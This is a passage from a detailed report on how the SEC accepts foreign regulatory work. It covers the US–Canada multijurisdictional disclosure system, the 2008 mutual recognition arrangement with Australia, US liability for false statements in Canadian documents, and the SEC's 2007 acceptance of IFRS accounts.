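The miner could also lose its eligibility. If a fall in its share price takes its float below $75 million, it can't start another offering on Form F-10. The SEC didn't expect companies to check their eligibility for annual reports continuously, so if the miner qualifies for Form 40-F at the end of its financial year, the SEC presumes that it still qualifies when it files the report. If it fails the test at the end of the following year, it has to write its next annual report on Form 20-F, following the SEC's requirements.

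### The Canadian rule for American companies

The provinces and territories regulate securities in Canada, so each had to issue its own orders to create the Canadian half of the system. They followed a shared document, National Policy Statement No. 45, which National Instrument 71-101 (NI 71-101) later replaced.

Under these rules, an eligible American company can sell securities throughout Canada with a prospectus written to US law. It updates the prospectus as US law requires, and can use its SEC filings as its regular Canadian reports. About 40 American companies, including IBM and General Motors, already had Canadian listings in 1991.

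The US and Canada treat violations slightly differently. The SEC considers a breach of a Canadian disclosure requirement to be a breach of its own as well. Under the official guidance on NI 71-101, in a version published by the Northwest Territories Department of Justice, a company that violates a US requirement may, depending on the circumstances, have also violated an equivalent Canadian one. In both countries, a violation doesn't automatically bar the company from using the system for that transaction.

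Canada also kept some of its own takeover rules. If Canadians held 20% or more of an American target's shares, the bidder had to follow Canadian rules on shares it had bought before the bid. If the bidder was an insider or the target itself, it also had to follow Canadian rules on valuing the shares.

Differences in provincial law complicated the exchange of concessions. US law had required bond issues to have an American trustee to act on behalf of the bondholders. The SEC agreed to let Canadian trust companies serve as sole trustee for bonds sold under the MJDS. But British Columbia did not yet allow an American trustee to act alone, so the SEC withheld the concession from that province's trust companies and from issuers incorporated under its company law.

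Canadian regulators also worried that Canadian securities dealers could lose work to American rivals if Canadian companies raised more of their money in the United States. Banks owned many of the Canadian dealers, and the Glass-Steagall Act limited how much business bank-owned dealers could do there. The Canadian regulators planned to monitor the effects and, if appropriate, hold hearings within two years. If the hearings showed serious and continuing harm to Canadian dealers, regulators in both countries would begin the formal process of changing the rules.

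## Who uses the US–Canada system and why no other country joined

For the financial year 2023, 146 companies filed annual reports on Form 40-F, the form for Canadian issuers that use the MJDS. According to the SEC's 2025 concept release, this number has risen and fallen since 2003 without a clear trend. The number of companies filing Form 20-F fell by almost a third between 2004 and 2016 and then recovered.

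*Recent Developments in International Securities Regulation* (Wolff 1995) reports that 50 Canadian issuers filed 70 registration statements, covering more than $11 billion of securities, in the system's first two and a half years, from July 1991 to December 1993. That is 28 filings a year. In 1989 and 1990, before the system existed, Canadian companies made 27 public offerings a year in the United States. These figures give no sign of a rush of new Canadian offerings, but they are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes takeovers and leaves out Canadian companies that kept using the ordinary forms.

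The SEC now expects about 52 filings a year on Form F-10 alone, according to its paperwork notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Some of the increase probably comes from the looser size test for Form F-10 and the withdrawal of Form F-9.

The SEC's estimates of the work needed for MJDS forms don't measure what the system saves. The SEC estimates that each Form F-10 takes about 30 hours and costs the issuer about $13,600 in outside fees. A prospectus takes longer than 30 hours to write, so the estimate must leave out most of the work on the Canadian document. For Form 40-F, the SEC's *Proposed Collection* (2025) gives 431 hours, without separating the time that companies would have spent on their Canadian reports anyway.

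All these figures describe Canadian companies in the United States. The Canadian half of the system had fewer potential users from the start, because few American companies had Canadian listings. Canadians can also buy American shares in New York, which gives an American company less reason to make a separate offering in Canada.

### Canadian companies on other forms

Canadian companies do not have to use the MJDS. Percentages in the concept release imply that about 74 companies incorporated in Canada filed on Form 20-F for 2023, or about a third of the 220 that filed on either that form or Form 40-F, the MJDS annual report. More than half of the 74 had most of their trading in the United States. Some probably did not qualify for the MJDS, because their float was too small or they had not reported in Canada for long enough, so the figure doesn't show how many eligible companies chose not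 to use it.

A company eligible for the US–Canada system (MJDS) could have good reason to use the SEC's ordinary forms instead. In April 1994 the SEC let foreign issuers on those forms register shares, bonds and other securities together, without saying how much of each they would sell. They could then wait and sell whichever investors wanted. According to Wolff, the SEC did not extend this option to companies using the MJDS.

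A large company that qualifies as a "well-known seasoned issuer" can also register quickly on the ordinary forms, because its registration statement becomes effective as soon as it files. But Mondaq's *Why Canadian Issuers Would Have Little to Gain from Becoming a WKSI* points out that a company already selling shares in Canada can extend the sale to Americans through the MJDS with very little extra cost or time. The MJDS offers less of an advantage to a company that wants to sell only in the United States, because it must still put a prospectus through the Canadian system.

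Houston and Jones (2002), in *Canadian Manager Perceptions of the US Exchange Listings*, examined whether the MJDS had produced the expected savings. They surveyed managers of Canadian companies with and without US listings, and compared the answers from managers of US-listed companies with answers collected before the system began. The results did not clearly show those savings.

Managers of companies with a US listing were concerned about reconciling their accounts to US GAAP and about American disclosure requirements. Those at companies without one worried more about lawsuits and the cost and general difficulty of listing, but their strongest response was that they didn't need a US listing. Houston and Jones concluded that American accounting rules irritated companies that had already listed but did not deter companies from listing.

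The survey recorded managers' impressions, and a manager who has only used the MJDS may not know what the ordinary route costs. At the time, the system also still required a reconciliation for share offerings, which Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets* describes as historically the greatest burden on issuers. Managers could therefore have been right that the system saved them little, even if it shortened the rest of the work.

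Counts of filings don't show how many companies would have sold securities in the United States without the system, and they may rise in some years only because the price of gold is high. A better test would compare Canadian companies whose float is just above $75 million with those just below it. The two groups should be similar except that only companies above the threshold can use Form F-10, so a difference in how much they raise from Americans would be evidence of the system's effect. A regulator would need other evidence to judge whether investors were worse off, such as how often companies later had to correct their documents.

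### The plans of 2007 and 2008

The SEC had hoped to add partners to the MJDS, but by 2007 its officials were working on a different kind of access.

*A Blueprint for Cross-Border Access to U.S. Investors* (Tafara and Peterson, 2007) proposed letting some foreign stock exchanges and broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, serve Americans without registering with the SEC. Tafara directed the SEC's Office of International Affairs. An exchange would apply for an exemption and show that its home country had comparable rules and supervision. Its home regulator would have to share information with the SEC, which would keep its power to pursue fraud. Tafara and Peterson called this substituted compliance.

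The MJDS helps a foreign company bring its securities to American buyers, whereas the blueprint would have helped American buyers reach the foreign exchange where the securities already traded, under the home country's disclosure rules. A foreign company might then have gained American shareholders without preparing any American document. *Talking the Talk, or Walking the Walk?*, a law article, argued for going further by letting foreign issuers themselves follow home rules in the United States, if those rules protected investors about as well as American rules did.

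In March 2008 the SEC (2008) announced how it would pursue the idea, which it called mutual recognition. It would first explore agreements with one or more countries, and before each agreement the SEC and the foreign regulator would compare their systems. The SEC would then consider a general procedure for other countries. It also needed a way to negotiate with Canada and the EU, where several regulators work under shared or similar laws.

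The talks with the EU began on February 1, 2008, when McCreevy met the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox. They told their staffs to intensify work that year on a framework for mutual recognition. In their joint statement (SEC, 2008), they warned that the regulators had limited resources for assessing the member states that wanted to take part.

Investment Executive reported that Canadian firms had hoped to go first in mutual recognition and were disappointed when the SEC chose Australia. In May 2008, the SEC and four Canadian regulators said they would agree by mid-June on a process for holding talks. According to the SEC's *Schedule Announced for Completion of U.S.–Canadian Mutual Recognition Process Agreement* (2008), the talks could lead to more freedom for exchanges and other financial firms. The MJDS already covered companies' disclosure documents.

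Only the Australian talks produced an arrangement. *Substituted Compliance* (2007), a reply to the blueprint from the perspective of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), explains that ASIC had already published policies on cross-border financial services. The two sides signed the arrangement on August 25, 2008, five months after formal talks began.

The SEC and ASIC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement* (2008) was narrow. On the Australian side it covered one exchange operator, ASX, and the brokers that traded there. The brokers could approach only certain types of American investor, mostly institutions and wealthy people, and had to warn them that the SEC did not supervise the firm directly. Each exchange or broker had to apply for its own exemption, and each regulator could set its own conditions. The regulators also promised to tell each other about important changes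 in their rules and to review their assessments at least every five years.

The SEC (2008) called the arrangement a pilot and expected to finish considering the first applications in early 2009. It was due to end in August 2013 unless the two sides renewed it. In May 2009, Australia was still the only entry under mutual recognition on the SEC's list of international arrangements. By 2025, the SEC described the Australian, European and Canadian plans together as possible systems it had considered in 2008. The plans seem to have had little practical effect, apart from two agreements that the SEC and ASIC signed alongside the arrangement. These provided for closer cooperation on supervision and enforcement across both markets, whether or not a firm had an exemption.

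### Why other countries stayed out

The financial crisis probably helped to stop the talks. Lehman Brothers collapsed three weeks after the SEC signed with Australia, and regulators had more urgent work. Cox, the SEC's chairman, left in January 2009. A contact at the Ontario Securities Commission had worried about this in May 2008, according to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The crisis and the change of chairman came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

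But the crisis can't explain why no country joined the MJDS between 1991 and 2007. The 2008 talks concerned exchanges and financial firms, so they would not have added a partner to the MJDS even if they had succeeded.

The work of assessing each country is a better explanation for the whole period. A host regulator has to study the foreign rules, find out how well the home regulator enforces them, and keep watching for changes. This takes almost as much work for a country with few companies that would benefit as for one with many. The concept release's figures allow a rough comparison of the countries that might seem natural partners.

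| Place of incorporation | Companies filing on Form 20-F or 40-F for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Canada | About 220 |
| United Kingdom | About 40 |
| Netherlands | About 30 |
| Australia | About 23 |
| Japan | About 15 |

If acceptance saved each company $100,000 a year, the 146 Canadian companies on Form 40-F would save $14.6 million a year in total, while Australia's 23 companies would save $2.3 million if all qualified. Canada was also easier to assess, because the SEC already knew its companies well.

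Some larger groups of foreign companies come from places that are harder to add to the system. About 318 companies were incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which the SEC says appear to have limited requirements for reporting news between annual reports. Israel had about 96, but it lets many of them report at home under American law, so there may be no separate Israeli document to accept.

The speed of the Australian talks is weak evidence that assessments take little work, because the SEC's staff had to assess only certain aspects of Australian regulation, for one exchange operator and its brokers. To accept Australian prospectuses for securities sold to the American public, they would also have had to compare the two countries' disclosure rules and judge how carefully ASIC reviewed documents.

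Another plausible reason is that the SEC had little to gain from a reciprocal arrangement, because few American companies needed a foreign regulator to accept their documents. According to Wolff, foreign issuers registered about $46 billion of securities with the SEC in 1993, while American companies sold $9.9 billion of shares internationally. American companies also borrowed $24.8 billion abroad, but about two-thirds of this was in Eurodollar bonds, which are dollar bonds sold outside the United States. Companies typically sell these to professional investors without the prospectus that a public offering requires.

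Foreign governments also had limited reason to negotiate. The SEC already makes concessions to their companies as foreign private issuers and requires nothing from their home countries in return.

The acceptance of IFRS further weakened the case for a European version of the MJDS. In November 2007, three months before Cox and McCreevy met, the SEC dropped the reconciliation for IFRS accounts, which gave many European companies the saving their officials had campaigned for. Form 20-F already followed IOSCO's list. A European MJDS could still have spared companies some drafting and an SEC review, but these benefits were smaller. This explains the lack of pressure for one after 2007. It explains less about the 1990s, when the SEC required a reconciliation for share offerings even from Canada and would probably not have offered another country better terms.

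The evidence suggests that Canada was unusual in having so many companies that could use the system and a regulator that the SEC knew so well. The crisis then ended a separate attempt to open the market to foreign exchanges and brokers. This is an inference from timing and numbers, and how much each cause mattered is uncertain.

### The SEC's questions in 2025

In June 2025 the SEC returned to the subject in its review of the foreign private issuer definition. It asked whether the MJDS was a good model for new partners and whether it had caused problems for investors or companies raising money, though it was not seeking comments on changes to the MJDS itself. It also asked which countries to consider, how to judge them, and whether to write a separate arrangement for each country or one covering several.

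The concept release briefly gives arguments for and against the arrangement. A partner's rules would have to protect American investors about as well as the SEC's own, but would not have to be identical. The two countries could adapt the arrangement to their circumstances and change it later. However, assessing countries one at a time would take the SEC's staff a long time, and the SEC might then be slow to react when a partner changed its rules.

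One of the SEC's questions was whether, if it created a new system, it should reduce the concessions for foreign private issuers from countries outside it. Doing so could change the incentives that had kept other countries out. At present, a British company keeps those concessions whether or not Britain negotiates. If the SEC reserved some of them for companies from partner countries, British companies would lose those concessions if Britain stayed out. The SEC would also face requests from many countries at once, which would worsen the shortage of staff for assessments.

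The comment period ended on September 8, 2025. By the summer of 2026, the SEC had proposed neither a new definition of foreign private issuer nor a new partner for the MJDS. In *SEC delivers on promise of reforms* (2026), the law firm Torys said that the MJDS would probably survive the review and that the SEC might offer something similar to other countries. It added that any new rules for foreign issuers might vary with the strength of regulation in each company's home country.

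## Keeping liability for false statements in the accepting country

A regulator that accepts a foreign document must also decide whose law applies if the document is false. It can defer to the home regulator on what the document must contain and still apply its own law to false statements in it. Suppose Canadian rules require a mining company to estimate its copper reserves by a certain method. The SEC can accept an estimate made by that method, and an American court can still hold the company liable if its managers invented the drilling results.

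Under the MJDS, the accepting country still applies its own liability rules for false statements. The SEC's 2025 concept release notes that the system includes no deference on enforcement. On the day of the vote in 1991, Breeden stressed that civil and criminal protections against fraud would still apply in full to any security offered or traded in the United States under the system. He added that the system could succeed only if the two countries kept cooperating closely on investigations.

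Liability matters more under the MJDS than on the ordinary route, because SEC staff usually don't review the prospectus before the sale. If the Canadian regulator misses a false statement, American buyers will rely on it, and their main protection under American law is the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution. An authority that accepted foreign reports on AI models would also have to decide whether to apply its own penalties for false statements in them.

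### What American investors can claim

The 1991 release lists the liability provisions that still apply to Canadian documents. Investors are most likely to use Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act.

| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, including the prospectus | The prospectus and oral sales statements | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities |
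| Who can sue | People who acquired the registered securities | Buyers, against whoever sold to them | Buyers and sellers, and the SEC |
| What investors must prove | A material falsehood or omission | A material falsehood or misleading omission | The same, plus intent or recklessness, reliance and a resulting loss |
| Main defence | Reasonable investigation, but not for the issuer | Reasonable care | No separate defence, but honest mistakes are not fraud |

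Under Section 11 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*), an issuer can be liable for an honest mistake, however carefully it checked the document. Investors can also sue its directors, the underwriters, and experts such as auditors and engineers for the parts they certified. These people can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements. The standard of reasonableness is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. Clearance by a Canadian or American regulator is not a listed defence.

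Damages under Section 11 depend on how much the investor lost. Someone who bought a share for $10 in the offering and sold it for $6 before suing has lost $4. If the company proves that a fall in the copper price caused $1.50 of the loss, it owes $2.50. An underwriter's liability is usually limited to the total price of the securities it underwrote.

Investors who buy later on an exchange can find Section 11 harder to use. They must show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This may be impossible if the company already had other shares on the market. Once the company has published an earnings statement covering at least 12 months after the registration took effect, anyone who buys after that must also prove that they relied on the registration statement. The SEC changed its rules in 1991 so that Canadian accounts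 on Form 40-F could serve as this earnings statement.

Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act (*Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*) lets buyers respond to a false statement by returning the securities to the seller and recovering the price with interest, less any income they received. If they have already sold the securities, they can claim damages. The seller has a defence if it didn't know the statement was false and couldn't have found out with reasonable care. A company cannot avoid these claims by putting a waiver in the offering terms, because the Act makes such waivers void.

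Rule 10b-5 covers many more statements, including those in annual reports and press releases, but investors have to prove more. They must show that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. For shares that trade actively, courts usually presume that investors relied on the false statement through its effect on the price, so an investor need not have read it. The SEC can bring its own case without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

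### Form F-X and the American agent

These rights are of little use if investors and the SEC can't bring the company into an American proceeding. The SEC's *Form F-X* (2022) therefore requires a Canadian company to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, including subpoenas, in SEC investigations and civil suits over the securities. Delivering papers to the agent has the same effect as delivering them to the company in person.

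The company must also make representatives available, in person or by telephone, to answer questions from SEC staff. It must promptly provide any information the staff request about its filings, its securities or trading in them.

A company that used Form F-10 or 40-F must replace any agent who resigns within six years after the company stops reporting to the SEC. A company that uses Form F-7 to offer new shares only to its existing shareholders does not have to file Form F-X, but it should name an American agent on the cover of Form F-7.

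Form F-X is one of the least time-consuming parts of the system. A 2021 Federal Register notice estimated that about 114 filers a year spend two hours each on the form, or 228 hours in total.

But the form doesn't guarantee that investors will be paid. If an American court awards them $20 million and all the company's assets are in British Columbia, they may need a Canadian court to enforce the judgment. The agent acts only for the company that filed the form, so investors may have to serve court papers on its Canadian directors in another way.

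### Filed and furnished reports

Liability also depends on whether a company files or furnishes a report. A company files its annual report on Form 40-F and furnishes other news on Form 6-K. According to the 1991 release, antifraud liability applies to both forms, but Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act applies only to Form 40-F.

Section 18 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement in a filed document if they relied on it and traded at a price that it affected. To avoid liability, defendants must prove that they acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was false, whereas under Rule 10b-5 investors must prove the defendant's state of mind. Section 18 is still hard to use because investors must show that they relied on the statement itself, not just on the market price.

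If a mining company overstates its yearly output in its Form 40-F and its quarterly output in a Form 6-K, an investor who read both could sue over either statement under Rule 10b-5, but only over the yearly figure under Section 18.

A company can face more liability for a furnished report if it later makes the report part of a registration statement. Some registration forms let it do this by incorporating a Form 6-K by reference, without reprinting it. If the miner does this with its quarterly report, buyers in the new offering can sue over the false output figure under Section 11.

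### When the Canadian document leaves something out

The hardest cases involve facts that Canadian rules don't require a company to disclose but an American investor would consider important. Under Section 11, a company can be liable for leaving out a material fact that it was required to state, or one that readers needed in order not to be misled by the rest of the document. The SEC's promise to accept good-faith compliance with Canadian requirements covers only the first kind of omission.

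The SEC changed which facts a company must state but did not permit companies to mislead. In a footnote to the 1991 release, it warned that investors could still argue that an omission made the document misleading. In another footnote, it said that MJDS registration statements remain subject to Rule 408, which requires a company to add any material information needed to keep its required statements from misleading readers.

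In the earlier example, the finance director has padded expense claims by a trivial sum. We'll assume that Canadian rules don't require the company to disclose this, and that an American court would consider it material.

| What the prospectus says | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|
| It gives the director's name and career, and does not discuss conduct or spending | The omission alone probably gives investors no claim |
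| It says that the company closely checks all spending by senior staff | Investors can argue that the omission makes this misleading |
| It says that no senior officer has broken the company's spending rules | The statement is false, whatever Canadian rules require |

The U.S. Supreme Court later made a similar distinction for Rule 10b-5 in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Investors complained that a company had not disclosed the threat to its fuel storage business from a coming limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. They argued that an SEC rule required this disclosure. The Court unanimously held that failing to make a required disclosure does not by itself support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers false and misleading statements. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

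The Court distinguished silence from half-truths, which it defined as statements that tell the truth "only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information" (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, 2024). It did not decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes, might apply to silence.

*Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements* (Powell, 2024) notes that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. For an MJDS document, those are mostly the Canadian rules that the SEC has adopted. If a company leaves out a fact that Canada requires it to disclose, the SEC can act, and buyers in the offering can sue under Section 11 if the fact is material. If Canada doesn't require that disclosure and nothing in the document is misleading without it, neither the SEC nor investors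 have an obvious claim.

This gap probably affects few important facts, because Canadian law requires a prospectus to disclose all material facts. The B.C. Securities Commission's *Guide for Use of the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System by Canadian Issuers* (2001) says that companies' MJDS documents must meet the American standard of materiality, and that Ontario's courts and securities regulator have consulted American cases when deciding whether a fact is material. The two countries' definitions still differ, but their decisions about what is material may differ less.

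The difference was larger for offers of new shares to existing shareholders. The SEC accepted the Canadian circular on Form F-7, but according to the guide, leaving out a material fact that readers needed could lead to statutory liability in the United States and not in Canada. American shareholders therefore had a right to sue that Canadian shareholders lacked.

### Where the investor bought the shares

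American liability protects only some readers of an accepted document, and some Americans are among those left out. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over alleged fraud at its Florida mortgage business. All eight participating Supreme Court justices ruled against them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*.

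In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Section 10(b), the law behind Rule 10b-5, covers trades in securities listed on American exchanges and other securities trades that take place in the United States. The location of the deception does not decide whether the law applies. A federal appeals court later held that the law does not cover purchases of a company's shares on a foreign exchange just because the company's shares are also listed on an American one.

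If a company is listed in both Toronto and New York, a Canadian who buys its shares in New York can sue under Rule 10b-5, but an American who buys them in Toronto generally can't, even if both relied on the same annual report.

How much investors can recover may depend on where they bought their shares. Ontario limits a company's liability for false statements in its regular reports to 5% of its market value or C$1 million, whichever is greater. Suppose a company is worth C$300 million, and a false report adds C$2 to the price of each share. Investors buy 5 million shares in New York and 20 million in Toronto before the truth comes out. The New York buyers lose C$10 million and can claim all of it under Rule 10b-5. The Toronto buyers lose C$40 million, but the company owes them at most C$15 million. They may recover more from other defendants who knew the report was false, because Ontario's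 limit does not protect those defendants.

Congress responded to *Morrison* a month later in the Dodd-Frank Act. According to the law article *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*, the act gave only the government wider reach over foreign trades. The SEC and the Justice Department can bring some cases over trades abroad if significant conduct took place in the United States or the fraud had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. Private investors still have to satisfy the *Morrison* test.

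### Barrick Gold and CannTrust

Barrick Gold, a Toronto mining company, files its annual report on Form 40-F. In 2013 investors sued it in New York under Rule 10b-5, alleging that it had misled them about Pascua-Lama, a gold and silver mine it was building on the border between Chile and Argentina. The mine's expected cost had risen from about $3 billion to more than $8 billion, and a Chilean court had stopped work on the Chilean side over environmental problems. In 2015 a judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. Barrick settled in 2016 for $140 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Investors also sued in Ontario.

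CannTrust, an Ontario cannabis producer, used Form F-10 to offer more than $170 million of shares in May 2019. That July, it disclosed that Canada's health department had found it growing cannabis in unlicensed rooms. Investors sued in both countries, and the American suits included claims under Section 11 and Rule 10b-5. In 2020 CannTrust sought court protection from its creditors. It later agreed to pay C$50 million into a trust for investors, and other defendants contributed to the settlement. Ontario prosecuted three of the company's former leaders, but a court acquitted them in 2022.

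Both settlements show that a company using Canadian documents can face large American claims, though they don't prove that the documents were false. CannTrust's insolvency also shows why it helps to be able to sue underwriters and others, since a company in serious trouble may be unable to cover investors' losses.

In both cases, investors accused the companies of hiding serious problems, which Canadian law also prohibits. Neither case depended mainly on a difference between Canadian and American disclosure requirements, so the two cases give little indication of how often a company gets into trouble for omitting something that only an American form requires.

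### Does liability cancel the saving?

A company that fears American lawsuits may add American-style disclosure that the SEC doesn't require and pay American lawyers to check the whole document. It is therefore unclear how much work the MJDS saves such a company.

This objection is partly right. Adding a paragraph takes little effort, and omitting it could contribute to a claim for millions. Directors and underwriters also need evidence of a reasonable investigation to use their defence under Section 11. Underwriters commonly ask American lawyers to confirm having found nothing misleading in the prospectus, and SEC acceptance does not remove the need for this work.

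But the company would have to pay for these checks on the ordinary route too, so they reduce its saving only if checking a Canadian document takes longer. Suppose an American prospectus costs $500,000 to draft and $200,000 to check. If the MJDS replaces the drafting with $50,000 of additions, the company saves $450,000 and still pays for the checks. If its lawyers then insist on another $250,000 of American-style disclosure, the saving falls to $200,000.

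The SEC's promise about good-faith compliance gives companies a reason not to copy the American form item by item, and *Macquarie* makes it somewhat safer to say nothing about a topic. Canadian law also holds companies, directors and underwriters liable for false prospectuses, so they can use much of the same checking for both countries.

Companies made some of the American additions because SEC rules required them, and would have done so even without the risk of private suits. In 2017 the SEC staff's manual listed a table of contractual obligations and information about off-balance-sheet arrangements among the extra disclosures on Form 40-F. Both can include commitments that the company has not recorded as debts.

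Liability may also keep some companies out of the American market, but the survey by Houston and Jones offers only limited evidence of this. It also doesn't show how much disclosure listed companies add. Comparing MJDS prospectuses with those that similar companies use only in Canada would give a better estimate of the added disclosure.

The objection is a good reason for a host regulator to state clearly which omissions it will accept, but a weaker reason to give up liability. If the SEC gave up liability, American buyers would depend on Canadian law for compensation. They might demand a higher return for that risk, which would offset some of companies' savings on documents and lawyers.

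## Accepting an accounting standard: the SEC's 2007 decision on IFRS

Under the MJDS, the SEC relies on Canadian regulators to review each prospectus, but no single regulator enforces IFRS. By 2007 almost 100 countries required or allowed IFRS, and some supervised their companies more closely than others. Before accepting IFRS accounts without a reconciliation to US GAAP, the SEC had to judge both the quality of the standard and how faithfully companies applied it.

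### Europe's switch and the 2005 roadmap

The question mattered little in practice before 2005. In *A Securities Regulator Looks at Convergence*, Nicolaisen (2005), then the SEC's chief accountant, counted about 1,200 foreign private issuers, of which only about 40 used IFRS in their SEC filings. But a 2002 EU regulation, which affected about 7,000 companies, required companies listed on EU regulated markets to use IFRS in their group accounts, generally from the 2005 financial year. Nicolaisen expected about 300 foreign issuers to file IFRS accounts with the SEC for 2005 and nearly 400 by 2007.

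These companies had to learn IFRS and still produce US GAAP figures. Nicolaisen set out a "roadmap" for ending the US GAAP requirement. Under it, both sets of standards had to be complete, of high quality and widely used, and investors had to understand the differences between them. He thought the two had to treat the same transaction in closely similar ways, though he didn't expect them to produce identical accounts. If all went well, the SEC's staff could recommend ending the reconciliation by the end of the decade. The speed would depend above all on what the staff found in the first large group of IFRS accounts, which would arrive in 2006.

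The roadmap expressed Nicolaisen's personal views, but others soon treated it as a plan. The SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, discussed it with McCreevy that April, according to IAS Plus' *SEC 'roadmap' to eliminating IFRS reconciliation* (2005). In October an SEC commissioner, Paul Atkins, spoke of a timeframe of 2007 to 2009, as quoted in IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner comments on reconciliation* (2005).

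Closer alignment depended on the IASB and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US GAAP. In the Norwalk Agreement of 2002, the two boards had promised to make their standards compatible as soon as practicable, a process known as convergence. A board could adopt the other's rule if it was better, and the two would write a new rule together if both existing ones were poor. In February 2006 they agreed on a list of projects for the next two years.

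### What the staff found in the 2006 filings

The SEC received fewer IFRS accounts than Nicolaisen had expected. It counted fewer than 200 foreign issuers filing them in 2006. Commissioner Roel Campos complained that only about 40 filings followed IFRS as the IASB issued it, "hardly a critical mass", according to IAS Plus' *SEC concern about 'IFRSs as adopted in...'* (2007).

The staff reviewed the annual reports of more than 100 companies that were using IFRS for the first time, including Volvo, BP and Air France-KLM. They sent the companies questions and published the correspondence. The SEC's *Staff Comments on Annual Reports Containing Financial Statements* explains that a question did not mean the company had made a mistake. In most cases, the staff asked for more information or clearer disclosure in future, and they told only a few companies to amend their reports.

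The results appeared in the SEC's *Staff Observations in the Review of IFRS Financial Statements* (2007). Nearly all the companies said they followed a national or regional version of IFRS, and most said they also followed the IASB's own text. But in the great majority of cases, the auditor confirmed compliance only with the national version. Campos's low figure probably leaves out many of these companies, since he was counting audited accounts.

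The staff also found that companies handled similar items differently:

- Companies in the same country or industry sometimes used different layouts for the income statement.
- Some companies classified research or exploration spending as investment in their cash flow statements, although the staff considered it an operating expense.
- Accounting for insurance contracts and for mineral exploration varied substantially, because IFRS had no full standard for either.
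- Companies used a range of methods for mergers between businesses under the same owner.
- The staff questioned whether various banks had followed IFRS when they estimated losses on loans.

Some of these choices could mislead a reader comparing two companies. Suppose two mining companies each take in 100 from operations before spending 20 on exploration. One treats the 20 as an operating cost and reports operating cash flow of 80. The other treats it as an investment and reports 100, although the two have done equally well.

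The review gave the SEC less evidence than the roadmap had called for. The staff said they had not assessed how companies applied any particular standard, and had reached no overall conclusion about compliance or consistency. They reviewed only companies registered with the SEC, a small fraction of all IFRS users. By the time of the final rule, they had told the SEC that the problems in IFRS accounts seemed no more common or serious than those in US GAAP accounts. This comparison is more useful to a host regulator than a list of errors, because companies make errors under any standard. But the SEC didn't give figures for it.

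### The proposal and the final rule

The SEC issued its proposal on July 2, 2007, the same day as the staff's observations. In the roadmap, Nicolaisen had wanted the two sets of standards to be closely aligned first, but the SEC now said that no particular degree of convergence was necessary, as long as the boards had a robust process for achieving more. It acknowledged that support for this process might weaken once the reconciliation was gone.

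The SEC received about 125 comment letters on the proposal and adopted it largely unchanged in Release 33-8879. The rule took effect on March 4, 2008, and covered accounts for financial years ending after November 15, 2007, so a company with a December year-end could use it for its 2007 accounts. Most supporters who commented on timing had suggested starting a year later, to give investors time to learn IFRS. The SEC replied that it was not waiting for any particular event.

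A foreign private issuer can leave out the reconciliation if it meets these conditions:

- Its accounts follow IFRS as issued by the IASB, without any deviation.
- A note to the accounts states this compliance explicitly and unreservedly.
- Its independent auditor gives an unqualified opinion that the accounts comply with IFRS as issued by the IASB.

The last condition deals with the gap the staff found in 2006. An auditor must now support a company's claim to follow the IASB's text, and may also confirm compliance with a national version in the same report.

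| Accounts | What the company and auditor confirm | Reconciliation to US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS as issued by the IASB | Compliance with the IASB's text | No |
| EU version, with no departure from the IASB's text | Compliance with both | No |
| EU version, with no departure from the IASB's text | Compliance with the EU version only | Yes |
| EU version, with a departure from the IASB's text | Compliance with the EU version only | Yes |
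| Another country's own standards | Compliance with those standards | Yes |

The SEC rejected suggestions to start with large companies or with those that had used IFRS the longest. Several commenters pointed out that the reconciliation was relatively more expensive for small companies, so starting with large ones would have delayed relief for the companies that needed it most.

The rule kept some American accounting requirements. Oil and gas companies still had to provide supplementary information under a US standard, because IFRS had nothing equivalent and most commenters on this point found the information useful. Some other items in Form 20-F referred to US GAAP. Commenters asked for a list of the matching IFRS provisions, but the SEC told companies to provide information that satisfied the purpose of each item.

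The rule was detailed but left some questions open. It applied to financial years ending after a certain date, but an annual report usually contains three years of accounts. The Center for Audit Quality (2008), which represents American audit firms, therefore listed among its implementation questions whether a company filing its 2007 accounts still had to reconcile those for 2006 and 2005. An acceptance rule that starts with a particular reporting year should specify how earlier years in the same document are treated.

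The SEC also accepted future changes to the standard, so when the IASB revises IFRS, companies can use the new text in their American filings without a new SEC decision. The SEC oversees the FASB directly, but it is one of many authorities that advise the IASB. To gain more influence, it joined the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency and IOSCO in proposing a new body to monitor the foundation that oversees the IASB.

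### Why the SEC refused national versions

Many commenters wanted the SEC to accept the EU's version of IFRS too. The EU doesn't apply a new standard until it has endorsed it, and it can leave parts out. In 2007 its version differed from the IASB's only in a set of hedging rules in IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments. David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, testified in October 2007 that the exception covered about seven paragraphs out of 2,000 pages, and that only about 30 of Europe's 8,000 listed companies used it (Senate Banking Committee, *International Accounting Standards*, 2010).

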